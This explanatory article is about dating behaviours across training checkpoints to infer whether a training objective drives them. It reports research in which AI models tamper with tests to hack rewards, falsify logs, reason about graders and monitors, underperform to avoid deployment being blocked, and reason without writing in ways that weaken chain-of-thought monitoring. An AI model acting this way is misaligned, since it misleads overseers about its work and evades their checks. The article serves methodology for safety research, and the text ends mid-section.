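# Inferring what a training objective drives from when behaviours appear in training

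## What the timing of a behaviour is supposed to show

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in many small steps. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Each checkpoint is a complete working model, so researchers can put the same questions to all of them, even months later, and find the point at which the model began to refuse dangerous requests, solve multi-step sums, or flatter its users.

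People often infer causes from the order in which behaviours appear during training. They take an early behaviour to be what the training was pushing towards and a late one to be a side effect. This requires only the checkpoints and a test, with no new training run. How reliable the inference is depends on how training changes a model, which differs from stage to stage.

### Stages and checkpoints

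Training starts with pretraining, in which the network reads a very large body of text and each step adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token a little better. The prediction loss measures its error. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI describe all the training stages of an open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025). The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" weighted towards mathematics, code and examples of written-out reasoning, and then on long documents in a shorter stage.

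Three kinds of post-training usually come next. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example conversations, still by predicting the next token. In preference training, the model trains on pairs of answers to the same question, and each update makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a program or a second model gives each a score, called the reward. The prediction loss and the reward are both training signals, meaning whatever the updates optimise.

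Not all developers use this order. The models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026) include Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran reinforcement learning (RL) before DPO, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which was trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection trained two separate models from one midtrained checkpoint, one for agentic work and one for alignment with human values, then merged them by training a final model on what both had learned. Knowing that a behaviour appeared during RL is therefore of little use without knowing what training came before it.

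In a simplified reinforcement learning update, the model writes several answers, called rollouts, to one prompt, and a scorer grades them. The update then raises the probability of the answers that did better than the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the gap. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that the basic version reinforces each action according to the sum of the rewards that come after it. This matters for by-products because language models usually get a single reward at the end, so every token in an answer receives the same credit, whether or not it contributed to the reward. Over many rollouts, irrelevant tokens should turn up about as often in bad answers as in good ones, so their credit should average out, but it does not always do so.

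### Driven, instrumental, by-product

Suppose developers train a coding model on programming tasks. They run automatic tests on the code it submits and give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. After several thousand steps, they notice that the model passes the tests more often, has started opening the test file before it writes anything, and now ends nearly every answer with the same stock phrase, such as "This should now work as expected."

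Passing the tests is a directly driven behaviour because the training signal gives a higher score to an output that passes than to an otherwise identical one that fails. If you break one line of the code in a finished answer and score it again, the reward drops to 0.

Reading the test file, by contrast, is an instrumental behaviour. Removing that step from the record without changing the submitted code would not change the reward. But a model that never reads the tests will submit passing code less often, so reading them helps to produce what the reward scores.

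The stock phrase is a by-product, since deleting it does not change the reward and forbidding it would not make the code any worse. Perhaps successful answers contained it slightly more often in the early steps and training reinforced it along with them, or perhaps it carried over from another task in the training mixture.

These labels depend on the signal as well as the behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what kinds of goals training selects for, also uses a coding agent as an example, but its reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates answers. If that reward model gave higher scores to cheerful endings, the stock phrase would be directly driven, and its curve over training might look the same.

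Real cases are harder to classify than the invented one. Reflection trained Beam on tasks with a simulated user who held back information, and some of those tasks required the model to ask follow-up questions. Afterwards the model also asked needless questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection treated this as leakage from one kind of task into another, which would make the extra questions a by-product. But it responded by adding penalties to the reward for ordinary conversation, which would have worked equally well if the earlier version of that reward had favoured the questions.

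### Driven is not the same as intended

Whether training drives a behaviour depends on what the signal scores, which may differ from what the developers intended. Developers can seldom score what they want directly, so they use a proxy reward, an imperfect score such as a set of tests, in place of the gold reward, a better measure of what they want (here, working software). Where the two rewards differ, training can drive behaviour that no one asked for. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* notes that coding agents in real training runs have learned to overwrite or tamper with the test cases instead of writing correct code. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. Training drives it as directly as it drives honest test-passing.

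Reward can diverge from the intended behaviour even without tampering. Some tests are wrong, and *The behavioral selection model* points out that an agent that cares only about passing the correct ones will get less reward than an agent that also satisfies the faulty ones. In a case from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on RL, the reward was a sum of independent terms, some for correct answers and some for good working habits. The model learned to collect the reward for habits, and at step 1302 the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell.

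Developers may also want a behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. If they want readable code but reward only passing tests, reinforcement learning doesn't directly train for readability, which stays roughly where SFT left it or drifts.

A training signal can directly drive a behaviour that nobody wanted, so the fact that a behaviour is unwanted doesn't show that it is a side effect. This matters when interpreting the behaviour's timing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models developed a habit of using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, which surprised the developers even though one reward had been favouring those metaphors.

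### Four inferences

Arguments from the order of appearance mostly come down to one of these:

1. What appears first is what the training signal drives.
2. What appears later is a consequence of what appeared earlier.
3. What was present before a training stage was not created by that stage.
4. Behaviours that rise together share a cause.

Each rests on an assumption that people rarely state.

Arguing that the earliest behaviour is the driven one requires assuming that the order depends only on how strongly the training signal reinforces each behaviour. It also depends on other things, above all how often the model already shows each behaviour when the stage begins. If the coding model comes out of SFT opening the test file in a third of its attempts and passing all the tests in one attempt out of fifty, file-reading may well look established long before test-passing does, although the reward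 scores only test-passing. An instrumental behaviour will often come first because the model needs it to succeed.

A strongly rewarded behaviour can also appear late, or never. Reflection wanted Beam to decline factual questions that it could not answer, so it gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Declining therefore had a higher expected reward than guessing whenever the model had less than a 50% chance of being right. But the model hardly ever declined, and RL can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. Reflection had to teach it to decline beforehand, with SFT examples of which 66% were refusals to guess. *The behavioral selection model* makes the same point about reward hacks: many current models probably finish RL without certain hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

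A behaviour may rise early in RL for reasons unrelated to what the reward scores. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this by running RL from successive checkpoints of the OLMo 2 model, once with correct rewards and once with random ones. From early checkpoints, neither had much effect. Later, correct rewards began to improve scores, and in mid-training large gains under random rewards appeared abruptly. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three of them. Since random rewards can sometimes raise a score that much, an early rise under the real reward is weak evidence about what that reward drives.

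The second inference, that a later behaviour is a consequence of an earlier one, holds only if the later behaviour depends on the earlier one and no third factor drives both at different speeds. *Emergent Misalignment* tested a small Qwen model at every checkpoint while fine-tuning it on flawed data. On medical data, hallucination (confident invention of facts) rose sharply early in training, and malicious traits followed some 18 to 22 checkpoints later. On mathematical data, hallucination rose but the malicious traits never appeared, so hallucination was not enough to produce them. The medical result is compatible with hallucination being a necessary step, and equally compatible with the medical data teaching both behaviours, one more slowly.

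Reward hacking raises the same question with more at stake. Researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack their coding rewards went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, a pattern called emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom studied the question in training environments outside a commercial lab in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* later used two other models and a comparable coding set-up, and found reward hacking but no emergent misalignment. It also describes the effect in the work of Golechha and colleagues as inconsistent, with low rates that varied a good deal between runs of the same recipe with different random seeds. If misalignment follows hacking in some recipes but not in others, the order in which they appear in any one run cannot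 by itself show that hacking caused the misalignment.

The third inference is much more secure, because it relies on little more than the fact that causes do not come after their effects. A checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning contains no reinforcement learning updates, so those updates cannot have caused its behaviour. This argument only rules out one possible cause, which is far easier than establishing what produced a behaviour, as the other arguments try to do. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* uses this kind of reasoning. The researchers applied Gemini's SFT data to a model that had only been through pretraining, and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT, not from RL. They declined to extend the claim to other model families.

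Even then, the inference assumes that the test measures the same behaviour before and after the stage, and that the stages are separate. In current practice they often are not, because developers make training data with earlier models. The SFT examples that taught Beam to decline questions, for instance, came from a previous Beam checkpoint that had already gone through RL on the same task. The behaviour was present before the new model's RL began, but RL on the earlier checkpoint had helped to produce it.

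A training stage can also change a behaviour it did not create. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracked how often the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The rate rose in SFT, fell sharply in DPO and rose again in RL. Someone who looked only at the SFT checkpoint could correctly say that RL had not created the behaviour, but would miss the changes in DPO and RL.

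Many things rise during training, so two behaviours can rise together without being related. Even when they share a cause, it may reveal little about what the objective drives. In an example from *The behavioral selection model*, passing tests raises both the reward a training system writes to its log files and the reward it uses for updates, but editing the log would not change the training. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* found a more informative shared cause. Several safety-related values in an Olmo 3 model rose during SFT and fell during DPO, and most of the fall reflected the model becoming less inclined to refuse. Finding this required a closer look at the DPO stage, because the curves alone did not show it.

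### What developers do with the answer

Classifying a behaviour matters because each kind needs a different fix. If the reward directly drives the unwanted behaviour, the reward has to change, sometimes in its form as well as its numbers. In the case from *What Broke & Why*, adjusting the size of the separate rewards would only have moved the exploit elsewhere, so the recommended fix was to reward good habits only when the answer was correct.

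If a behaviour is instrumental, the reward has no faulty term to remove. Developers can hide the test file, or decide that reading it is harmless and leave it alone. Penalising the behaviour may weaken the ability it supports. If the behaviour is a by-product, the first place to look is the data or another task in the training mixture. Ai2 describes a case in which preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the interpretability company Goodfire used the open training data to trace such changes to their source. Even when developers know which stage produced a behaviour, it may be hard to fix. The Google DeepMind team that had traced Gemini's safety properties to SFT reported in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* that removing the offending examples from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

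Developers can also leave the reward as it is and change the training instructions to ask for whatever the reward already favours, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learns the behaviour, but as something it was told to do. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that this makes the habit of following instructions more likely to survive training. The technique makes sense only if the reward drives the behaviour. If the behaviour is a by-product, developers would be asking the model for a habit that the reward never favoured.

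## Measuring when a behaviour begins

The onset of a behaviour is the first training step at which its rate reaches a stated threshold, for example the first step at which a coding model cheats in a quarter of its answers. To find an onset, researchers give each checkpoint a set of prompts and measure how often a judge detects the behaviour. Anyone who claims that one behaviour came before another is comparing two onsets. Each onset depends on the researchers' choice of prompts, judge, checkpoints and threshold, so other reasonable choices can reverse the order.

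### Prompts

Researchers should give every checkpoint the same prompts, so that a change in the rate reflects a change in the model. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model on the same 76 scenarios and counted the answers that contained reasoning about evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and similar strategies. The rate was 25% after SFT and 12% at the end of RL. With so few scenarios, one changed answer moves the rate by 1.3 points, and the 95% confidence intervals (16–36% and 5–20%) overlap. But because the scenarios were the same, one can compare the two checkpoints scenario by scenario. The behaviour disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in 3. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

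Counting the behaviour in the rollouts from training requires no extra sampling, but the prompts then change from step to step. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded the rate of reward hacking this way in 325 coding runs, with 16 problems per step by default. Some runs deliberately started with the problems on which the untrained model cheated most, so their early rates can be high because of the problems rather than anything the model has learned.

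Prompts for the same task can also have different onsets. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether small language models could finish a repeated sequence. A model learned to do this earlier for some sequences than for others, so they measured the onset separately for each sequence. Averaging over many prompts can make a series of sudden changes look like a slow climb, so an onset applies only to the prompts used to measure it.

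### Judges

For some behaviours a program can decide whether an answer counts, but the program's rules still affect the measured onset. In one environment that Deng and colleagues used, the model could write its own test function and earn full reward by passing it. They counted an answer as a hack if the test function was rigged or weaker than the real tests, even when the code was correct. In their other environment the model could see a few example tests, and they counted an answer as a hack only if it passed every example and failed all the hidden tests. The first definition is broader, so a 50% hacking rate doesn't mean the same thing in both environments.

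For behaviours such as deception, researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. Alparslan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the main judge and scored every answer again with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two judges agreed on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at step 200, where the measured behaviour peaked, and on 88% at the final checkpoint. GPT-4o flagged 46% of the answers at the peak. If Gemini had flagged as many at random, the two would have agreed about 50% of the time, so the judges were least reliable at the peak. The 88% agreement should also be compared with chance, because two judges who each flag 12% of answers at random would agree 79% of the time.

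Some measures of agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, correct for chance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which included models fine-tuned on insecure code, used alpha to check its judges. Two judges from different developers scored 100 answers, spread evenly over low, middle and high scores, and the main judge scored the same answers again to test its consistency.

Model judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 model judges with human raters on material in eight Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as the humans did, but they agreed with the humans only 58–66% as much as the humans agreed with one another. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a checkable answer. A study that relies on model judges therefore needs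 some human labels too. For example, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) followed coding models as they learned to exploit faulty tests. Its two model judges agreed on 94% of labels, and their average label matched human annotators on 92% of the audited examples.

A judge that works at one checkpoint may fail at another, because the model's language changes during training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined how often checkpoints of its o3 model reasoned about being graded or monitored. As RL went on, the model used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to mean a grader or monitor outside the scenario. The researchers noticed this only through extensive manual review. A keyword search for "reward" and "evaluation" would miss the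 new vocabulary, making the reasoning appear to start later than it did. Adding "scoreboard" to the search might have the opposite effect, because it could count mentions of a scoreboard inside a game. In one environment the researchers tracked many possible definitions of "eval awareness" side by side, which at least shows whether a trend depends on the wording of the definition.

It helps to have people label answers from early, middle and late checkpoints without knowing the training step. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for runs with a flaw deliberately built into the reward. Five of the researchers labelled 120 answers from before, around and after the estimated onset, without seeing the step or the reward. All five gave the same label to 85 of the answers, and at least three agreed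 on each of the others.

### Checkpoints

An onset can't be measured more precisely than the gap between checkpoints allows. Pythia, a family of open models made for studying training, comes with 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Baherwani and colleagues used a binary search to avoid testing them all. If the final model could do the task, they tested a checkpoint in the middle, kept the half that had to contain the change, and repeated until they had neighbouring checkpoints, one that failed and one that succeeded. This takes about eight tests. They recorded the midpoint as the onset, so if the model failed at step 4,000 and succeeded at step 5,000, the onset would be 4,500, with an error of up to 500 steps.

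A binary search works only if the model keeps the behaviour once it has it. Baherwani and colleagues checked that this was true of their tasks, but it isn't true of the Olmo 3 scenarios. There, the behaviour rises above the 40% threshold at step 75, drops back, rises above it again at step 200 and ends at 12%. A binary search would start from the final checkpoint, where the behaviour is below the threshold, and would wrongly indicate that it had never arisen.

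Two events can look simultaneous when checkpoints are far apart. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tested about ten checkpoints from each of three models for two types of attention head, the components that let a model use information from earlier tokens. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it the first time. Sink heads attend mostly to the first token, whatever the text contains. In Pythia 1B, both types first pass their thresholds at the checkpoint at about 6 billion training tokens. The previous checkpoint was at about 1 billion, so either type could have come first, and Xu attributes the coincidence to the spacing.

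The beginning and the end of the record cause a similar problem. The earliest published checkpoint of OLMoE, one of the other models, comes after 20 billion tokens and already contains induction heads. They therefore formed at or before that point, and a table that gives their onset as 20 billion tokens may date them too late. A behaviour that hasn't appeared when training stops might have appeared if training had run a little longer. Researchers can test more of the saved checkpoints around a suspected onset, but they can't test ones that the developers didn't save.

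### Thresholds

Three recent studies of reward hacking use three different definitions of onset.

- Deng and colleagues take the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.
- Beigi and colleagues require a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row. A hack is an answer that scores at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the full ones.
- Wang and colleagues require two conditions at once. The flawed reward must exceed the clean one by a set amount (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12), and a set share of the highest-scoring answers (15, 20, 25 or 30%) must use the shortcut. This gives 12 pairs of thresholds. The onset is the step that the most pairs produce, and the earliest and latest of the 12 dates form an interval.

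These three definitions would probably give different onsets for the same run. A 50% rate means that hacking has become the norm, while the rule with 12 pairs is closer to the point at which the shortcut starts to appear. Wang and colleagues look only at the highest-scoring answers, where a rewarded shortcut should be over-represented, so a 15% share there may correspond to a much smaller share of all answers. Onsets from different studies therefore can't be compared to see which behaviour came first.

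The choice of threshold can also reverse the order in which behaviours appear within a single run. Suppose behaviour A becomes more common by 0.4 percentage points per step and levels off at 20%, while behaviour B rises by 0.2 points per step until the run ends. With a threshold of 10%, A's onset is step 25 and B's is step 50. With a threshold of 25%, B's onset is step 125 and A never reaches the threshold. Someone who assumes that the reward drives the earlier behaviour would pick A with the first threshold and B with the second. Setting the threshold at half of each behaviour's own maximum doesn't solve the problem, because B's maximum depends on when the run ends.

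Real curves cross in the same way. This table shows, in billions of training tokens, when the share of sink heads reached various levels in the three models that Xu measured:

| Share of all heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 30% | 80 | 264 | 104 |
| 50% | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| 70% | never | 264 | 1,677 |

OLMoE's measured onset is earlier than OLMo's at the 10% and 30% thresholds, and later at 50% and 70%. OLMo has the same onset date at every threshold because its share rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Its onset therefore seems to barely depend on the threshold, but the true dates could lie anywhere in that 147-billion-token gap.

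### Sampling error

Researchers estimate each rate from a limited number of answers, so they tend to date rare behaviours too late. If a behaviour's true rate is 1%, the chance that 100 independent answers contain no example is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A behaviour with a rate of 10% is almost certain to appear in the same 100 answers. Suppose both behaviours begin at the same checkpoint and their rates stay constant. If researchers sample 100 answers per checkpoint and take the first sighting as the onset, they will date the rare behaviour at least one checkpoint late 37% of the time, and at least two checkpoints late 13% of the time. Catching a 1% behaviour with 95% probability takes about 300 answers. Severe misbehaviour is often rarer than mild misbehaviour, so it may appear to begin later only because the samples are too small.

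Noise can also make the measured onset too early. If a behaviour stays at 20% throughout training and the threshold is 25%, then with 100 fresh answers at each checkpoint, the measured rate will reach the threshold at any one checkpoint about 13% of the time. Over ten checkpoints, it has roughly a 76% chance of crossing at least once. Requiring two crossings in a row, as Beigi and colleagues do, lowers that chance to about 13%. Wang and colleagues average each curve over five steps for a similar reason, and ignore the shortcut's share at any step with fewer than 20 high-scoring answers. Both methods can blur or delay a real and sudden onset.

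### Seeds and intervals

Training the same recipe with a different seed (the random starting numbers of a run) changes the onset. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times. When they used the median onset of five runs to estimate the median of the other five, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average. They therefore treat an onset as a distribution rather than a single number. If a run never reaches 50%, they enter its last step as the onset. This keeps the run in the data, but makes it look like a run that crossed the threshold late. The median is unaffected as long as more than half of the runs cross the threshold, but an average would be misleading.

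A report should state which sources of uncertainty its interval for an onset covers. The intervals that Wang and colleagues give cover only the choice of threshold within one run, not how far the onset would move with another seed. The narrowest, steps 91 to 95, is for a model that learned to add a rewarded closing phrase. The widest, steps 301 to 443, is for a model that learned to write in a three-part format, which spread gradually. The intervals of Alparslan and colleagues cover the choice of scenarios, but not variation between seeds or disagreement between judges.

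To find which of two behaviours comes first, it is better to compare their onsets within each run than to compare their onset intervals across runs. Models learn everything faster in some runs than in others, so the onsets of A and B can spread over the same range of steps even if A comes first every time. If A and B were equally likely to come first, A would lead in three runs out of three 12.5% of the time, and in five out of five 3% of the time.

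### Unprompted, elicited and internal

The measured onset of a behaviour also depends on how hard researchers try to elicit it. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) found that image-generating models could have an ability before ordinary prompts elicited it. Other methods of eliciting the ability all began to work at about the same training step, regardless of the seed. Measuring with ordinary prompts would have put the onset too late, by however long the model took to connect the prompt with an ability it already had.

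Some elicitation methods add something the checkpoint lacks. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint before it, which then did much better at the task. The earlier checkpoint didn't have the ability, since the researchers supplied the missing part from the later one, but the result does show that most of what the task needed was already in place.

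To find when a coding model understood how to exploit its faulty tests, Beigi and colleagues had judges read the reasoning that the model wrote while solving problems, asked the model directly about a fixed set of solutions, and read its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. About 33% of the knowledge of exploits that direct questions brought out was missing from the written reasoning. Activations crossed the onset threshold at step 96 and answers to direct questions at step 103. This seven-step lead is weak evidence that the internal signal comes first, because it depends on where the researchers set the cut-offs on two different scales. They also used the model at step 200 to work out which activation pattern to look for, so they could have missed an early form of the knowledge that the model stored differently.

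Researchers can also change what a checkpoint believes and measure how its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) planted opposite beliefs in two copies of the same checkpoint, one that its grader rewarded finishing the task and the other that it rewarded honesty. The copies' rates of deceptive behaviour differed slightly for an early RL checkpoint and much more for a late one. Counting lies without planting the beliefs might not have revealed this change. But two checkpoints can only show that sensitivity to the planted beliefs grew somewhere between them, and planting a belief alters the model being measured.

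Tests that prompt for a behaviour or examine the model's internals will usually date it earlier than observations of what the model does unprompted. If a study dates behaviour A by direct questions and behaviour B by what the model does unprompted, A may seem to come first only because of the method. Written reasoning is a particularly uncertain guide because, as OpenAI warns, a model may stop writing down thoughts that still affect its answers.

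### What a report needs to state

Readers can check a claimed order only if they can redo the comparison with other choices. For that, a report needs to give:

- the prompts, and whether every checkpoint received the same ones;
- the judge's instructions, and how well it agreed with humans at early and late checkpoints;
- the checkpoints tested, including the last one before each onset;
- the number of answers per checkpoint and of seeds, and how the researchers treated runs that never crossed the threshold;
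- whether each onset comes from unprompted behaviour, elicitation or activations;
- the rate at every checkpoint.

The rates matter most, because readers can use them to try a different threshold. Alparslan and colleagues publish theirs for all 16 checkpoints, so anyone can see that a 40% threshold gives two crossings. A claim that behaviour A came before behaviour B is well supported if A crosses first at every reasonable threshold and in nearly every seed, and if each of those runs has a saved checkpoint where A has passed the threshold and B has not.

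## Finding the training stage in which a behaviour arose

The coarsest way to use timing is to find the stage of training in which a behaviour grew, by running the same test on checkpoints from the start and end of the stage. A large change across a whole stage shows up under most reasonable thresholds, so this method avoids many of the problems of comparing two onsets. OpenAI has done this for o3, which wrote more and more often in its reasoning about who or what would check its work.

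### The rise during capabilities training

In scenarios built to tempt it into misbehaving, the released o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment." Experiments showed that these remarks influenced how often it then misbehaved, so OpenAI examined earlier checkpoints to find out where the remarks came from. Safety training was an obvious candidate, because models normally practise on tasks of this kind during that stage.

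The remarks appeared before any safety or alignment training. The researchers tested checkpoints from an earlier portion of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at improving its capabilities. Over that portion, the share of answers with such a remark rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations. The share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, which were hard engineering problems, so o3 had not begun to suspect an alignment test in every task.

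OpenAI also tracked a broader category it calls metagaming, meaning any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the scenario. In one scenario, the instructions prohibited using code for intermediate calculations. The model considered using it anyway but decided not to because someone might inspect the calls. This counts as metagaming even though the model took no view on whether it was in a test. Metagaming rose on both alignment and capability evaluations, and OpenAI has seen the same increase in more recent RL runs.

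### Checking simpler explanations

RL can lengthen a model's reasoning, and a model that writes more will mention everything more often. The researchers checked for this effect in a scenario called Log Falsification, where the model records readings above a permitted limit and comes under pressure to falsify them. The share of answers with metagaming rose steadily over training while the number of reasoning tokens per answer stayed roughly constant, so length can't explain the rise in that scenario.

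Talk of tests could also have become a verbal habit, like the stock phrase of the hypothetical coding model in the first section. OpenAI has evidence against this from a question-answering task whose prompt states that the model is being evaluated. In the default version, scoring above a threshold blocks the model's deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. In the reversed version, scoring below the same threshold blocks deployment, which removes that reason. The researchers tried many definitions of awareness of being evaluated and found a significant increase over training only in the default version, whereas a verbal habit should have grown in both.

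o3 does not seem to have become better at recognising tests during capabilities RL. When the researchers asked the model afterwards whether a transcript came from real use or from an evaluation, its accuracy did not improve significantly over this period. OpenAI takes this to suggest that RL changed how readily the model mentioned the possibility of a test, not its ability to recognise one. If so, the ability and the habit arose at different times. The ability was already there at the start of the period, from pretraining or some earlier step, so a study that measured only the ability would have found no change.

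Reward hacking is another possible cause, because it sometimes leads to wider misbehaviour. But successful hacking stayed very rare across o3's training environments during this period. The researchers also ran some of Anthropic's tests for emergent misalignment and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. So o3 did not have to succeed at cheating graders before it learned to think about them.

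### What the date rules out

The remarks reached 20.6% before safety training began, so the rise did not require it, unless the capabilities stage used examples written by an earlier, safety-trained model.

The increase appeared during capabilities RL, and only training updates change the weights between checkpoints, so something in those updates produced it. Capabilities RL was therefore enough to make these remarks more common in the model that entered that stage. A different starting model might respond differently. In Olmo 3, for example, similar remarks had already become more common during SFT.

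A single run can't show whether the effect depends on capabilities RL coming first. When OpenAI gave further capabilities training to models that had already been through safety training, the models' reasoning about the reward process also increased. OpenAI did not investigate this in depth, but the result suggests that safety training doesn't prevent the effect when it comes first.

### Between the last capabilities checkpoint and release

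That safety training was not needed for the rise says little about what it did afterwards. OpenAI compared the last capabilities checkpoint with the released o3 on several scenarios, and the changes went in different directions:

- In the Impossible Coding Task, the model faces a software problem with no solution and may falsely report that it has solved it. Metagaming barely moved, from 62.1% to 58.3% of answers.
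- In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.
- In the question-answering task where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

All of o3's later training took place between those two models, so these changes could have come from any part of it. Attributing them to safety training alone would require checkpoints from immediately before and after safety training.

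The fall in Log Falsification has two possible explanations. Later training may have taught o3 to report the readings honestly because that was the right thing to do, leaving it little reason to think about who was checking. Or o3 may have learned to stop writing about the checks while still taking them into account. Either would produce an honest log and a reasoning trace that doesn't mention the checks, but they predict different behaviour when the model believes that nobody will look or that the grader prefers a falsified log. OpenAI says it can't yet tell them apart.

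The other two scenarios give a little evidence that later training didn't teach o3 a general rule against writing about oversight. Such a rule should have lowered the rate in all three scenarios, but in one it more than doubled. If o3 did learn not to write about oversight, this must be specific to some settings, perhaps those most like the safety training tasks. OpenAI also explains why metagaming could survive alignment training while the model continues to write about it. A model that fails an alignment task because it misjudged what the grader wanted can improve by adjusting its guess, which may be a smaller change than starting to act on the intended values.

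All of these rates come from scenarios written to provoke the behaviour. OpenAI flagged and manually confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in ChatGPT. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports far higher rates from a November study by OpenAI, in which six models voiced suspicion of being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of Codex. These studies used different models and ways of counting, so their figures can't be plotted on the same curve as o3's.

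### Unwritten reasoning and pretraining

The less reassuring reading requires o3 to be able to take graders into account without writing about them. Models seem to get the ability to reason silently largely from pretraining. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined models' ability to solve problems with no written reasoning and to control what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities make the written reasoning a worse guide for a monitor. Models whose base models had lower perplexity were better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes in architecture also improved it. RL and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning.

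Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average pretraining loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining reduces L, so a lower perplexity means that pretraining has gone further.

Unlike the evidence about o3, much of the evidence here compares whole models instead of checkpoints from one run. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with how well the finished model reasons without writing. But newer models also differ in architecture and later training. For example, draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers several times and so can compute more before it writes anything. A correlation across models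 can't separate the effects of such changes from those of pretraining as cleanly as a comparison of checkpoints from before and after a single stage could.

Unwritten reasoning and perplexity also seem to have improved at different times. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement beginning with GPT-5.3. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured unwritten reasoning by how long people need to answer questions that a model gets right half the time. That time has doubled about every year since 2019, and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. If pretraining progress were the only source of the ability, its growth should have paused while perplexity barely changed. A trend fitted to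 14 models could hide a pause, and Mowshowitz raises the possibility that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens distorted the perplexity comparison. Pretraining is probably the largest source of the ability, but these figures are consistent with there being others.

The role of the training stage is even less clear for control over written reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that such control increased with model size but quickly decreased with more post-training, which seems to conflict with the finding that RL can increase it. Both may be right, since RL on different mixtures of tasks can have different effects. In that case, saying that the control came from RL is an incomplete answer. Inc. Russia, summarising the study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, also reports that in some trials the models with more control were no more successful at getting past monitors.

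This makes the silent reading possible for o3 but doesn't make it likely. A person could think "a script will compare these numbers" in a few seconds, so a model would need little unwritten reasoning to act on such a thought. Finding out whether o3 did so requires studying its behaviour, because counting what it wrote can't show this.

### Measuring the grader's influence directly

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking, the tendency to act on beliefs about the grader, without relying on written reasoning. A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and observed whether its behaviour changed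 to match.

The method works like this:

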